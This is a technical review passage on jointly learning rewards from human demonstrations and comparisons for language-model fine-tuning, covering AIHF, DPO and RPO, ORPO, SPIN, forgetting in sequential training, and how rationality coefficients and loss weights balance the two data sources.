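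$$\pi_i=\frac{|\mathcal D|}{|\mathcal D|+S_i}\,\pi_{\mathcal D,i}+\frac{S_i}{|\mathcal D|+S_i}\,\pi_{\mathcal P,i},\qquad S_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{n_{ij}}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of comparisons between responses *i* and *j*. The correction factor 1/(π<sub>*i*</sub> + π<sub>*j*</sub>) is the average number of draws from the policy before one of the two appears. With two responses, it is always 1.

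With more than two responses, the factor depends on the policy. The derivation replaces the number of comparisons that response *i* won with π<sub>𝒫,*i*</sub> times *S<sub>i</sub>*. This substitution is correct when *S<sub>i</sub>* uses the policy from comparisons alone, but the formula uses the joint policy.

The weighted-average formula is only an approximation when there are more than two responses. Suppose 100 demonstrations split 10, 10 and 80 among three responses, and raters judge each pair 100 times and split evenly. Maximizing the pooled likelihood directly gives probabilities of 0.256, 0.256 and 0.488. Putting these into the formula gives 0.279, 0.279 and 0.460, which add up to 1.02 rather than 1.

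The claim that pooling reduces variance doesn't depend on this formula. If both likelihoods are correct and share one reward, standard maximum-likelihood theory implies that their information adds up, so in large samples the joint estimate is at least as precise as either separate estimate. The paper's preceding formula, which uses the raw counts instead of the two separate policies, is exact.

### The tutorial's bounded demonstration loss

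Zeng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AIHF, restate the objective with a separate weight on each term. Only the ratio of the weights affects which reward fits best, so this is the same problem with *w* written as a fraction. They also cite work that treats learning from demonstrations and from comparisons as imitating one target policy using different data.

Their algorithm makes a more important change. The difference *r*(*x*, *y<sub>E</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*) has no upper limit, so they pass it through log σ, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. Demonstrations then get the same shrinking factor as comparisons, which protects the reward model when the policy lags behind.

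But training with the new loss no longer maximizes the demonstration likelihood. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform, λ = 1, and demonstrators write the first response 60% of the time. The likelihood is highest when the policy also writes it 60% of the time. With the logistic loss, the best reward gap between the responses is the demonstrators' log-odds minus the policy's log-odds. The best policy for that reward has log-odds equal to the gap. Both conditions hold only when the policy's log-odds are half the demonstrators', so the policy writes the first response only 55% of the time.

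The updates also have to be gradual. If each round fits the reward completely and then solves for the policy, a policy that starts at 0.50 alternates between 0.50 and 0.60 forever. In general, the log-odds at the balance point equal the demonstrators' log-odds divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.1 the balance point is 0.59, so the distortion is small for the low values of λ that keep the policy close to the highest-scoring responses.

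### What solving for the policy adds

The exact examples don't show the advantage over SFT that Zeng and colleagues expect from learning a reward. In them, any policy that gives every response some probability is the best policy for the reward

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward therefore rules out no policies, and the demonstration term alone gives the SFT policy. All the gains in those examples come from pooling the data.

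*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning more broadly. For AIHF, the calculation above suggests that solving for the policy matters only when the reward model is less flexible than the policy, or when the training procedure reaches different solutions.

Suppose 70 of 100 demonstrations for one prompt apologize, and one of two does for another. A policy fitted to each prompt separately would apologize 70% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. If the reference policy apologizes half the time on both prompts and the reward has a single weight for apologies, the best fit is 71/102, or about 70%, for both. Sharing the weight improves the estimate for the second prompt if the same preference applies to both, but makes it worse if the recipient of the second reply dislikes apologies. A policy network also shares features between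 prompts, so the advantage of a separate reward model depends on whether it shares them more usefully than the policy network does.

Reinforcement learning can also use prompts that have no demonstrations, since the reward model can score the policy's responses to them. This helps only where the scores are reliable. If the reward model is as flexible as the policy and its scores on new prompts don't help, the developer can write both likelihoods directly in terms of the policy and avoid the inner optimization.

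## Joint objectives that train the policy directly

To write both likelihoods in terms of the policy, one needs a way to read a reward off it. Solving the Boltzmann formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V_r(x)$$

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this cancellation in 2023. They put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and trained the policy on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The same substitution turns AIHF's joint objective into

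$$\max_\pi\; w\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E_{\mathcal P}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The method Li and colleagues call Direct AIHF adds *w* times the log-probability of the demonstrations to the DPO objective. Training needs no reinforcement learning and no new responses from the policy.

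### The constraint that drops out

In AIHF, the policy must be optimal for some reward in the reward model's class. The direct objective removes this constraint, so the policy can be any that the network can express. As the previous section showed, removing the constraint makes no difference if each response's reward can be set freely and the reference policy gives every response some probability. It does make a difference when the reference policy gives a response zero probability.

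Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison prefers the first to the second. The two reference probabilities cancel, which leaves a DPO loss of

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\right)^{\lambda}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(*y*<sub>2</sub>) = 0 and π(*y*<sub>1</sub>) > 0. The policies (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.01, 0, 0.99) therefore fit the data equally well, although the last one nearly always produces a response that nobody has judged. The two-stage pipeline can't yield the last two policies, because it keeps the third response at its reference probability of zero. Its policy approaches (1, 0, 0) as the fitted reward gap grows.

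A demonstration of the first response adds −*w* log π(*y*<sub>1</sub>) to the loss. Neither this term nor the DPO loss can be negative, and both are zero when π(*y*<sub>1</sub>) is 1. The new term is positive everywhere else, so the only minimum is (1, 0, 0) for any positive *w*. A small weight makes the slope towards this minimum gentle. At *w* = 0.01, the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) has a loss of only 0.007.

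*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. DPO can still end at (0.5, 0, 0.5), but here the cause is narrow coverage rather than the dropped constraint. That policy is the limit of the best policies for rewards that put the third response 1.5λ above the first, as the second response's reward falls far below both. In that limit the reward fits the single comparison perfectly, so a two-stage pipeline could learn it too. This second version is more realistic for language models.

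### New demonstrations or reused comparisons

Some researchers collect the responses to be imitated separately, and others use the preferred response from each comparison. The formula for the added term is the same in both cases.

If raters in the email example have compared only B with C and prefer C, a separately collected demonstration of the polite answer A adds human information about a response that no comparison covers. Training the policy to imitate the preferred response instead makes C more likely, which adds only an assumption that C is also better than responses the raters haven't seen. This guards against strange responses but also makes A less likely.

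A term on preferred responses is therefore a regularizer, and it can weaken the preference that DPO learns from the same comparisons. Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities, raters prefer the first 60% of the time, and λ is 0.1. A policy trained with DPO alone would produce the first response 98% of the time. A policy trained only to imitate the preferred responses would produce it 60% of the time, since the second response is preferred in the other 40% of pairs. Minimizing the combined loss gives 94% at *w* = 0.01 and 68% at *w* = 0.1.

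### A guard against an uncertain reward

Liu and colleagues derive the added term without treating the imitated responses as evidence. They start from the problem that a reward fitted to limited comparisons may be far too high for responses outside the data, and look for a policy that does well even if the reward is chosen to make it look bad:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{comparison}}(r)\Big\}$$

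Here *y* comes from the policy and *y*<sub>0</sub> from a *baseline policy* chosen by the researcher. The objective needs a baseline because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The inner minimization favors a reward that makes the policy look poor next to the baseline, but a reward that contradicts the comparisons has a higher comparison loss. Lowering the reward of a response that nobody has compared does not raise this loss, so the policy does best to avoid such responses. The factor η sets the weight of the pessimism relative to the comparison loss.

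The next step is to swap the order of the maximization and the minimization. Solving for the best policy inside then gives the Boltzmann policy, and the reward terms collapse into that policy's log-probability of the baseline response. What remains is

$$\eta\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)$$

So the demonstration weight *w* equals ηλ. Writing the loss in terms of the policy removes the Boltzmann denominator. Yang and colleagues had set aside a similar term for reward models because of that denominator.

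The swap is valid if, for example, the average of any two candidate rewards is also a candidate. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition, but the rewards a given neural network can express generally don't. Under their assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against any policy the comparisons cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of comparisons. But the constant is large: if rewards range from 0 to 5, one factor in the bound is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees little for datasets with fewer than several million comparisons. The theorem also sets both η and λ roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the weight *w* falls roughly as 1/*N* and the regularizer has less effect as comparisons accumulate.

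The gradient shows why tuning λ can't replace the added term. For one comparison, DPO moves the policy in the direction

$$\lambda\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where Δ is the gap in implicit reward. Changing λ makes this step longer or shorter but leaves its direction alone. Because only the gap matters, DPO can reduce its loss while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. The imitation term adds a separate push towards *y*<sub>0</sub>, which changes the direction of the update and continues after DPO's own push has faded.

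Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They tested it in the training set-ups of two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models. One set-up used the UltraFeedback comparisons and the other used a smaller public mixture. DPO substantially lowered the probability of the preferred responses, while RPO lowered it much less. RPO also beat DPO on prompts like those in the training data and on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

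In these experiments, the baseline responses were the preferred responses from the comparisons. The results therefore support using the term as a regularizer but don't show what separately collected demonstrations would add. This is easy to miss because Zeng and colleagues list RPO among the methods that use both demonstrations and preferences, and Li and colleagues describe Direct AIHF as having the same formulation as RPO. Although the formula is the same, the two methods were tested on different kinds of data.

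### ORPO: imitation without a reference policy

Hong, Lee and Thorne removed the reference policy as well, in *ORPO* (2024). Their method combines SFT and preference training in one stage that starts from a model without prior SFT. *RainbowPO* (2024), which puts several such losses into one notation, gives the loss as

$$-\log p(y_w\mid x)-c\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{1-p(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{1-p(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

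Here *p* is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so long responses don't score low just because they are long. The factor *c* weights the comparison term, so dividing the loss by *c* gives the demonstration term a weight of 1/*c*. The imitated response is again the preferred one, so the demonstration term reuses the comparison data.

The comparison term uses odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. For example, if the preferred response has *p* = 0.6 and the target log-ratio is 2, *p* for the rejected response would have to fall to 0.08 with probabilities, but only to 0.17 with odds. The rejected response often shares most of its wording with the preferred one, so suppressing it heavily would damage both.

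ORPO saves memory by dropping the reference policy, but its loss is no longer a joint likelihood under one reward. The implicit reward measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, whereas ORPO's log-odds depend only on the response's current probability. A common phrase can therefore score well even if training has not made it more probable.

### Self-play on demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the DPO loss to demonstration contrasts. In round *t*, the current policy π<sub>*t*</sub> writes a response *y′* to each demonstrated prompt, and training minimizes

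$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_E\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_E\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

where *y<sub>E</sub>* is the demonstration. The resulting policy becomes π<sub>*t*+1</sub>, which serves as both the writer and the reference in the next round. Zeng and colleagues present this as a game in which one player learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses and the other learns to write responses that pass for demonstrations. The implicit reward lets one network play both parts.

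How far to train in each round depends on λ. The ideal score for demonstration contrasts is the log-ratio of the expert's distribution to the policy's. If a round fits the implicit reward to this score exactly, it multiplies the difference in log-odds between expert and policy by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 2 the difference halves, and at λ = 1 the policy matches the expert after one round. At λ = 0.1 the factor is −9, so unless training stops well before the best fit, the policy overshoots the expert and each further round moves it further away.

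Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN on UltraChat, starting from a Mistral SFT model. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second. Overshooting could explain this pattern, but the experiment doesn't test that. A policy trained with a separate reward model, also fitted by contrasting demonstrations with model outputs, reached 6.33 and then 6.60.

SPIN uses no comparisons, so its contrasts can be added to DPO:

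$$\max_\pi\; w\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_E)-\hat r(x,y'))\big]+\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))\big],\qquad \hat r=\lambda\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Li and colleagues call this Self-Play AIHF. Unlike the plain log-probability term, the contrast directly lowers the probability of what the policy currently writes. In Liu and colleagues' version of the three-response example, a policy at (0.5, 0, 0.5) would write the third response half the time, and each contrast with a demonstration of the first would make the third less likely. But the policy has to keep writing new responses. In their 7-billion-parameter experiment, Li and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts and generated fresh responses to them in each epoch.

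That experiment used separately collected data, with 208,000 UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Direct AIHF and Self-Play AIHF both averaged just over a point higher than DPO on six benchmarks. However, language models wrote the UltraChat dialogues and GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback judgments, so the human information was indirect at best. The starting policy had also been trained on UltraChat, so the demonstration term may have worked mainly by keeping the policy from forgetting what it had learned from those dialogues.

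In their smaller experiments with Pythia models, Li and colleagues used 10,000 selected preferred responses from Anthropic-HH as demonstrations and drew the comparisons from the rest of the dataset. Because the two sets came from different pairs, the demonstration term added judgments that were not in the comparisons. The demonstrations were still model outputs that raters had picked, rather than better answers written by experts.

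### Forgetting when training runs in sequence

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for joint training: a second stage of training undoes part of the first. In the two-response example above, running SFT to convergence after DPO would return the policy from 98% to 60%, completely undoing the preference training.

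Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed amount above the lowest achievable combined loss, however long each stage lasts. The proof covers a simplified model with fixed features, and it shows only that such datasets exist. It also assumes that DPO comes first, as it does when developers fine-tune an already aligned model for a new task, whereas the usual two-stage pipeline starts with SFT. They argue that a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting in the usual order either, because it applies to the prompts in the comparison data and not to those in the SFT data.

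Minimizing the sum of the two losses avoids the problem but needs more memory and time, since every step has to process both kinds of data. Fernando and colleagues propose two cheaper methods:

- ALRIGHT chooses at random between a DPO step and an SFT step. If it picks DPO with probability *q*, the average update is the same as for the weighted sum, with a demonstration weight of (1 − *q*)/*q*. In the simplified model, its distance from the lowest combined loss shrinks towards zero as training continues.
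- MAXRIGHT estimates how far each loss is from its own minimum, multiplies the DPO gap by *q* and the SFT gap by 1 − *q*, and takes a step on whichever is larger. It requires separate training runs beforehand to estimate the two minima.

The comparisons came from Anthropic-HH and the demonstrations from Alpaca-GPT4, a separately collected set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4 rather than people. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B at three demonstration weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the win rate is how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's response to one from the Anthropic-HH test data. The sequential runs have no explicit weight, so their columns correspond to SFT shares of three quarters, one half and one quarter.

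| Method | MMLU, *w* = 3 | MMLU, *w* = 1 | MMLU, *w* = 1/3 | Win rate, *w* = 3 | Win rate, *w* = 1 | Win rate, *w* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Weighted sum | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

All three joint methods raised the win rate by at least 18 points. The MMLU results are much weaker. Each method scored slightly below sequential training at one of the three weights, although Fernando and colleagues say their methods consistently beat the baselines. The weighted sum took up to 58% longer to run than sequential training, while the alternating methods took little extra time. The experiment compares ways of scheduling the same two datasets and has no run that replaces the GPT-4 answers with preferred responses,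 so it can't show how much of the gain depends on having separate demonstrations.

### Since 2025

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists joint training of this kind among the remedies for forgetting, along with a successor called unified fine-tuning (UFT). Wang and colleagues proposed UFT in 2025 to combine instruction tuning and preference training in a single objective based on an implicit reward. Another remedy, averaging the model's weights from before and after preference training, needs no joint objective, but merging two models did not reduce forgetting in the *Mapping* paper's own experiments.

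The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that sequential training is still the norm. It warns that each round of training can weaken the results of earlier rounds, and argues that researchers should measure forgetting across the whole pipeline instead of after a single step.

Direct objectives also lack the pipeline's separate reward model, which can score responses that the policy generates during training. DPO with an SFT term learns only from a fixed dataset. Zeng and colleagues cite a test on Anthropic-HH in which GPT-4 rated the PPO policy better in 42% of cases and the DPO policy better in 30%, with the rest tied. They conclude that reinforcement learning still seems necessary to get the most out of preference training. The self-play form recovers part of this advantage by using fresh responses, but it assumes that each one is worse than the demonstration.

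## How the two sources are weighted

A method that fits one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons must weight the two sources. In a joint objective, the demonstration weight *w* sets this balance explicitly. Several other settings also affect the balance, and developers often choose them for unrelated reasons.

### Where a weight can hide

| Setting | How it shifts the balance | Example |
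|---|---|---|
| Demonstration weight *w* | Multiplies the demonstration term | At *w* = 0.5, ten demonstrations count as five |
| Rationality coefficients | Set how strongly each kind of choice depends on the reward | DemPref uses 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons |
| KL coefficient λ | Gives demonstrators a coefficient of 1/λ in a joint likelihood | At λ = 0.1, demonstrators have a coefficient of 10 |
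| Dataset sizes | A sum treats observations equally, while separate averages treat sources equally | With 1,000 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, separate averages make each comparison count ten times as much as a demonstration |
| Response length | A sum over tokens grows with length, while an average doesn't | For a 200-token response, the sum is 200 times the average |
| Batch mixing | Makes the more common kind of pair count more | Six comparisons and two demonstration contrasts give *w* = 1/3 |
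| Reward scale | Gives more influence to the reward with the larger spread when two rewards are added | Doubling one model's scores doubles its influence |

Li and colleagues describe *w* as reflecting the relative size of the two datasets. Because their objective averages each source separately, counting every observation equally in their 7-billion-parameter experiment would have required a *w* of 3.4. Their formula also discounts the log-probability of later tokens. With a discount factor of 0.99, a token 100 places after the first counts 37% as much.

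Putting scores on a common range doesn't determine how much influence each one has. *STAGE* (2026), a method for training a language model on several preference scores at once, notes this limit of its own normalization and adds a separate weighting rule.

Leaving β out of both formulas sets it to 1, which assumes that demonstrators and raters respond equally strongly to a given difference in reward. Ghosal and colleagues list the Atari papers by Christiano and Ibarz among those that omit β. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also sets the equivalent parameter to 1 for simplicity.

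In AIHF, the joint method of Li and colleagues, omitting β has a different effect. Both Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues derive the comparison likelihood from the Boltzmann policy, which divides the reward by λ, but they leave λ out of the final comparison formula. The demonstrators' coefficient is then 1/λ and the raters' is 1. At λ = 0.1, the objective models demonstrators as ten times as sensitive to the reward as raters, though the derivation gives no reason for this difference.

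### A loss weight is not a rationality coefficient

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equal probability, and 8 of 10 demonstrations and 6 of 10 comparisons favour A. With all coefficients equal to 1, the pooled data favour A in 14 of 20 cases, so the best estimate of the reward gap is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The table shows what happens if the researcher halves either the demonstration weight or the demonstrators' rationality coefficient, β<sub>D</sub>.

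| Treatment | Gap from demonstrations alone | Gap from comparisons alone | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| β<sub>D</sub> = 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Halving the weight turns the counts into 10 out of 15 and moves the estimate towards the comparisons. Halving β<sub>D</sub> changes the demonstration likelihood itself, so the estimate is the gap Δ that maximizes

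$$8\log\sigma(\Delta/2)+2\log\sigma(-\Delta/2)+6\log\sigma(\Delta)+4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Noisier choices get less weight, but they also imply a larger reward gap between the options, because a noisy demonstrator who still picks A 80% of the time must value A much more than the alternative. Here the two effects almost cancel.

How much less they count follows from the derivative of the log-likelihood. Let *p* = σ(βΔ) be the probability of choosing A. The derivative with respect to Δ is β(1 − *p*) if the person chooses A and −β*p* if the person chooses B. Its average is zero, and its variance is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely one choice determines the gap:

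$$I(\Delta)=p\,\beta^2(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,\beta^2p^2=\beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

When two answers are nearly equal, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to 1/4, so the information from each choice grows with the square of β. Halving β quadruples the number of choices needed to reach the same precision.

The parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. Raising β makes each comparison more informative about the reward gap between the two options, but only until the choices become predictable. For a gap of 1, the information peaks at a β of about 2.4, and at β = 10 it is about 1% of the peak.

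Adjusting the loss weight can't correct a wrong coefficient β, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true reward gap between options A and B is 0.85. Raters have a β of 1 and choose A 70% of the time, while demonstrators have a β of 0.5 and choose A 60% of the time. Assuming a β of 1 for both groups, with equal amounts of data from each, gives an estimated gap of 0.63. Halving the demonstrations' weight *w* raises the estimate to 0.70, but only *w* = 0, which discards the demonstrations, gives 0.85. With the correct β for each group, the estimate is 0.85 at any weight.

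Changing a source's loss weight is equivalent to changing its assumed noise level only if the likelihood has no denominator. DemPref drops the denominator for demonstrations, which leaves a log-likelihood of β<sub>D</sub> times the demonstration's reward. Its β<sub>D</sub> of 0.1 is therefore a loss weight and doesn't describe how noisy the demonstrator is.

### Measuring rationality with known rewards

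Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β from data improves reward learning. They gave a person a known reward, asked for feedback according to it, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. In the main experiments, they calibrated β on four known rewards with five queries each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more queries.

Most of the simulations use a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours and a goal in one corner. The reward assigns a value to each colour, and the four values form a vector of length 1. The researchers limited the possibilities to 1,000 such vectors to compute the belief exactly. They measured *regret*, which is 0 if the policy trained on the inferred reward does as well as one trained on the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than random movement.

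When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted coefficients were off by an average of 0.054 for demonstrations and 0.060 for comparisons. Using them gave about as little regret as using the true β. Assuming β = 1 did much worse when the people were noisier than that value implies. When they were more reliable, the assumption hardly affected regret, although the inferred colour values were further from the true ones.

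Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β to demonstrations helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about how their moves would turn out. For a person with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could be due to chance.

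With optimistic people, the best-fitting β varied between rewards, so a value calibrated on one reward wasn't reliable for another. With extremely short-sighted people, β was stable, but nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well. So a good fit to the calibration data doesn't guarantee that the method can recover the reward.

In a second simulation, a car drove among other vehicles on a three-lane road, and its reward depended on its lane and on crashes. Fitting β again helped with people who were short-sighted and those who focused on intense moments.

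### Why overestimating β is worse

Three propositions from the paper explain why assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a value:

1. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β.
2. The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases.
3. If the person chooses *c* when *c*\* is better, the likelihood of the true reward *r*\* falls exponentially with the assumed coefficient β̂:

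$$P(c\mid r^*,\hat\beta)\;\le\;\exp\!\big(-\hat\beta\,[\,r^*(c^*)-r^*(c)\,]\big)$$

If the mistake lowers the reward by one unit, the bound is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.007 at β̂ = 5. A correct choice in a comparison can at most double the likelihood of the true reward relative to a coin flip, from 0.5 to 1. A mistake can reduce that likelihood almost to zero, so one error at a high β̂ can outweigh many correct answers.

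The first two propositions are too strong. If A is truly one unit better than B, a flawless person chooses A, but a candidate reward that puts A two units ahead fits this choice better than the true reward does at any positive β̂. For comparisons, the true reward does always fit a correct choice better than any reward that ranks the pair the other way. The proof of the second proposition covers only β̂ at zero and in the limit of very large values, and confidence doesn't always rise steadily in between.

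The third proposition is sound, and the simulations support it. When the demonstrators were short-sighted, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from the fitted β, while raising it to 5 made them worse.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it. This advice depends on their choice to fix the length of the reward vector. If the reward can take any scale, halving both coefficients doubles the fitted reward and leaves its ranking of answers unchanged. Only the ratio of the coefficients then affects the balance between the sources, so underestimating the raters' β shifts that balance in the same way as overestimating the demonstrators' β.

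### When to ask for a comparison first

Ghosal and colleagues found that when a person is equally reliable at both, a demonstration is more informative than a comparison only at high β. At low β, the best comparison provided more information, even though the person chooses a demonstration from a much larger set.

In an invented example, a person has 16 options and wants one of them. The learner knows only that it is one of four candidates. The wanted option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. A demonstration is a choice from all 16 options, while a comparison is a choice between two of the four candidates.

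| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.69 bits | 0.47 bits |

A noisy person usually demonstrates one of the 12 irrelevant options, which reveals little. The comparison leaves out those options. A reliable person nearly always demonstrates the wanted option, which identifies it among all four candidates at once, whereas the comparison may not include it.

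The advantage at low β depends on choosing an informative query. Ghosal and colleagues compared the most informative query of each kind, but most language-model datasets contain pairs that nobody selected for informativeness. In this example, a comparison between two irrelevant options would reveal nothing.

Starting with demonstrations is therefore not always the best policy, even though the Atari and DemPref experiments both began that way. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Bıyık and colleagues, which compares two orders for collecting the same data, whereas the question here is whether a learner with a limited number of queries should use any of them on a demonstration.

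An active learner uses β both to choose a query and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested correct and default β values for each step in simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and commands to stop. When the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1, correct values were especially important for choosing queries because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. When the true values were 1 for demonstrations and 0.5 for comparisons, and the default was 10, the learner mostly asked for demonstrations whichever values it used, and correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

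### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The screen showed each reward as a set of values, one for each colour. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. Participants steered with arrow keys at six steps per second, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see each path and how long it spent on each colour.

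The researchers tested each reward using a β fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four, for a total of 35 trials. The fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (*p* = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (*p* = 0.34), where participants chose nearly perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (*p* = 0.0001).

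The 35 trials come from only seven people, so they are not independent, and these *p*-values may overstate the evidence. Participants were also following a displayed rule, so the study doesn't show whether people would be equally reliable when expressing their own preferences, which is what a developer needs to know. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that a known reward may be hard to instil outside such experiments, and suggest averaging over the possible rewards instead.

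### Separating reliability from reward scale

Calibrating β requires a known reward because choices determine only the product of β and the reward. For example, a very rational player with little at stake behaves just like an irrational player with a lot at stake (*Blind Inverse Game Theory*, 2025). Kaufmann and colleagues also conclude that estimating β requires a calibration reward.

Another anchor that fixes the scale can take its place. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) builds a reward from several components and requires their weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The choices then determine both the weights and the noise level, if the compared pairs differ in enough ways. This constraint is a convention about units, so the resulting β is meaningful only under that convention.

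A joint fit only needs the ratio of the two coefficients, which can be estimated from the data if both sources reflect the same reward. In the example with 8 of 10 demonstrations and 6 of 10 comparisons, setting the raters' β to 1 gives a perfect fit with a reward gap of 0.41 and a β<sub>D</sub> of 3.4. But one pair of answers isn't enough to tell whether the demonstrators are more reliable than the raters or just like A more.

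A second pair of answers tests the ratio. If raters prefer answer C to B 55% of the time, the same ratio predicts that demonstrators who write one of the two will write C 67% of the time (again with equal reference probabilities). In general, *k* independent pairs give 2*k* frequencies and *k* + 1 unknowns (*k* reward gaps and one ratio), which leaves *k* − 1 checks.

These checks assume that each source's β is the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if raters' attention can vary freely between pairs, any reward that ranks each pair the way most raters do can fit the choice frequencies exactly. Neither more comparisons of the same kind, nor a larger reward model, nor a prior belief can resolve this ambiguity alone.

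### Choosing weights for language models

A developer can't choose *w* by maximizing the training objective. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is never positive, so the objective is highest when *w* is zero. The developer can instead train with several values of *w* and choose the one that gives the highest likelihood to held-out data. If these data include both demonstrations and comparisons, the developer has to weight them against each other, which is the original problem again. If they include only comparisons, the test favours a small *w*, because the held-out comparisons cover the same kinds of responses as the training comparisons and don't measure any improvement the demonstrations bring on other responses.

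Collecting new comparisons avoids much of this difficulty. The developer trains a policy at each of several weights, has each policy answer new prompts, and asks raters to compare the answers. This tests the behaviour each weight produces, including responses outside the original data. But it takes a full training run for each weight, and the raters are still the final authority. Li and colleagues also tried several values of *w*, but scored the resulting models on benchmarks.

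The closest thing to a calibration reward for language models is a set of questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use them to check annotators, and one of its models gives each annotator a separate rationality coefficient, β. A known answer shows which response is better but not by how much. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a β of 2.2 if the typical reward gap is one unit, and 1.1 if it is two, so accuracy on shared questions can rank raters by reliability but can't determine the scale of β. It also doesn't show how reliable demonstrators are, since picking a good answer and writing one are different tasks.

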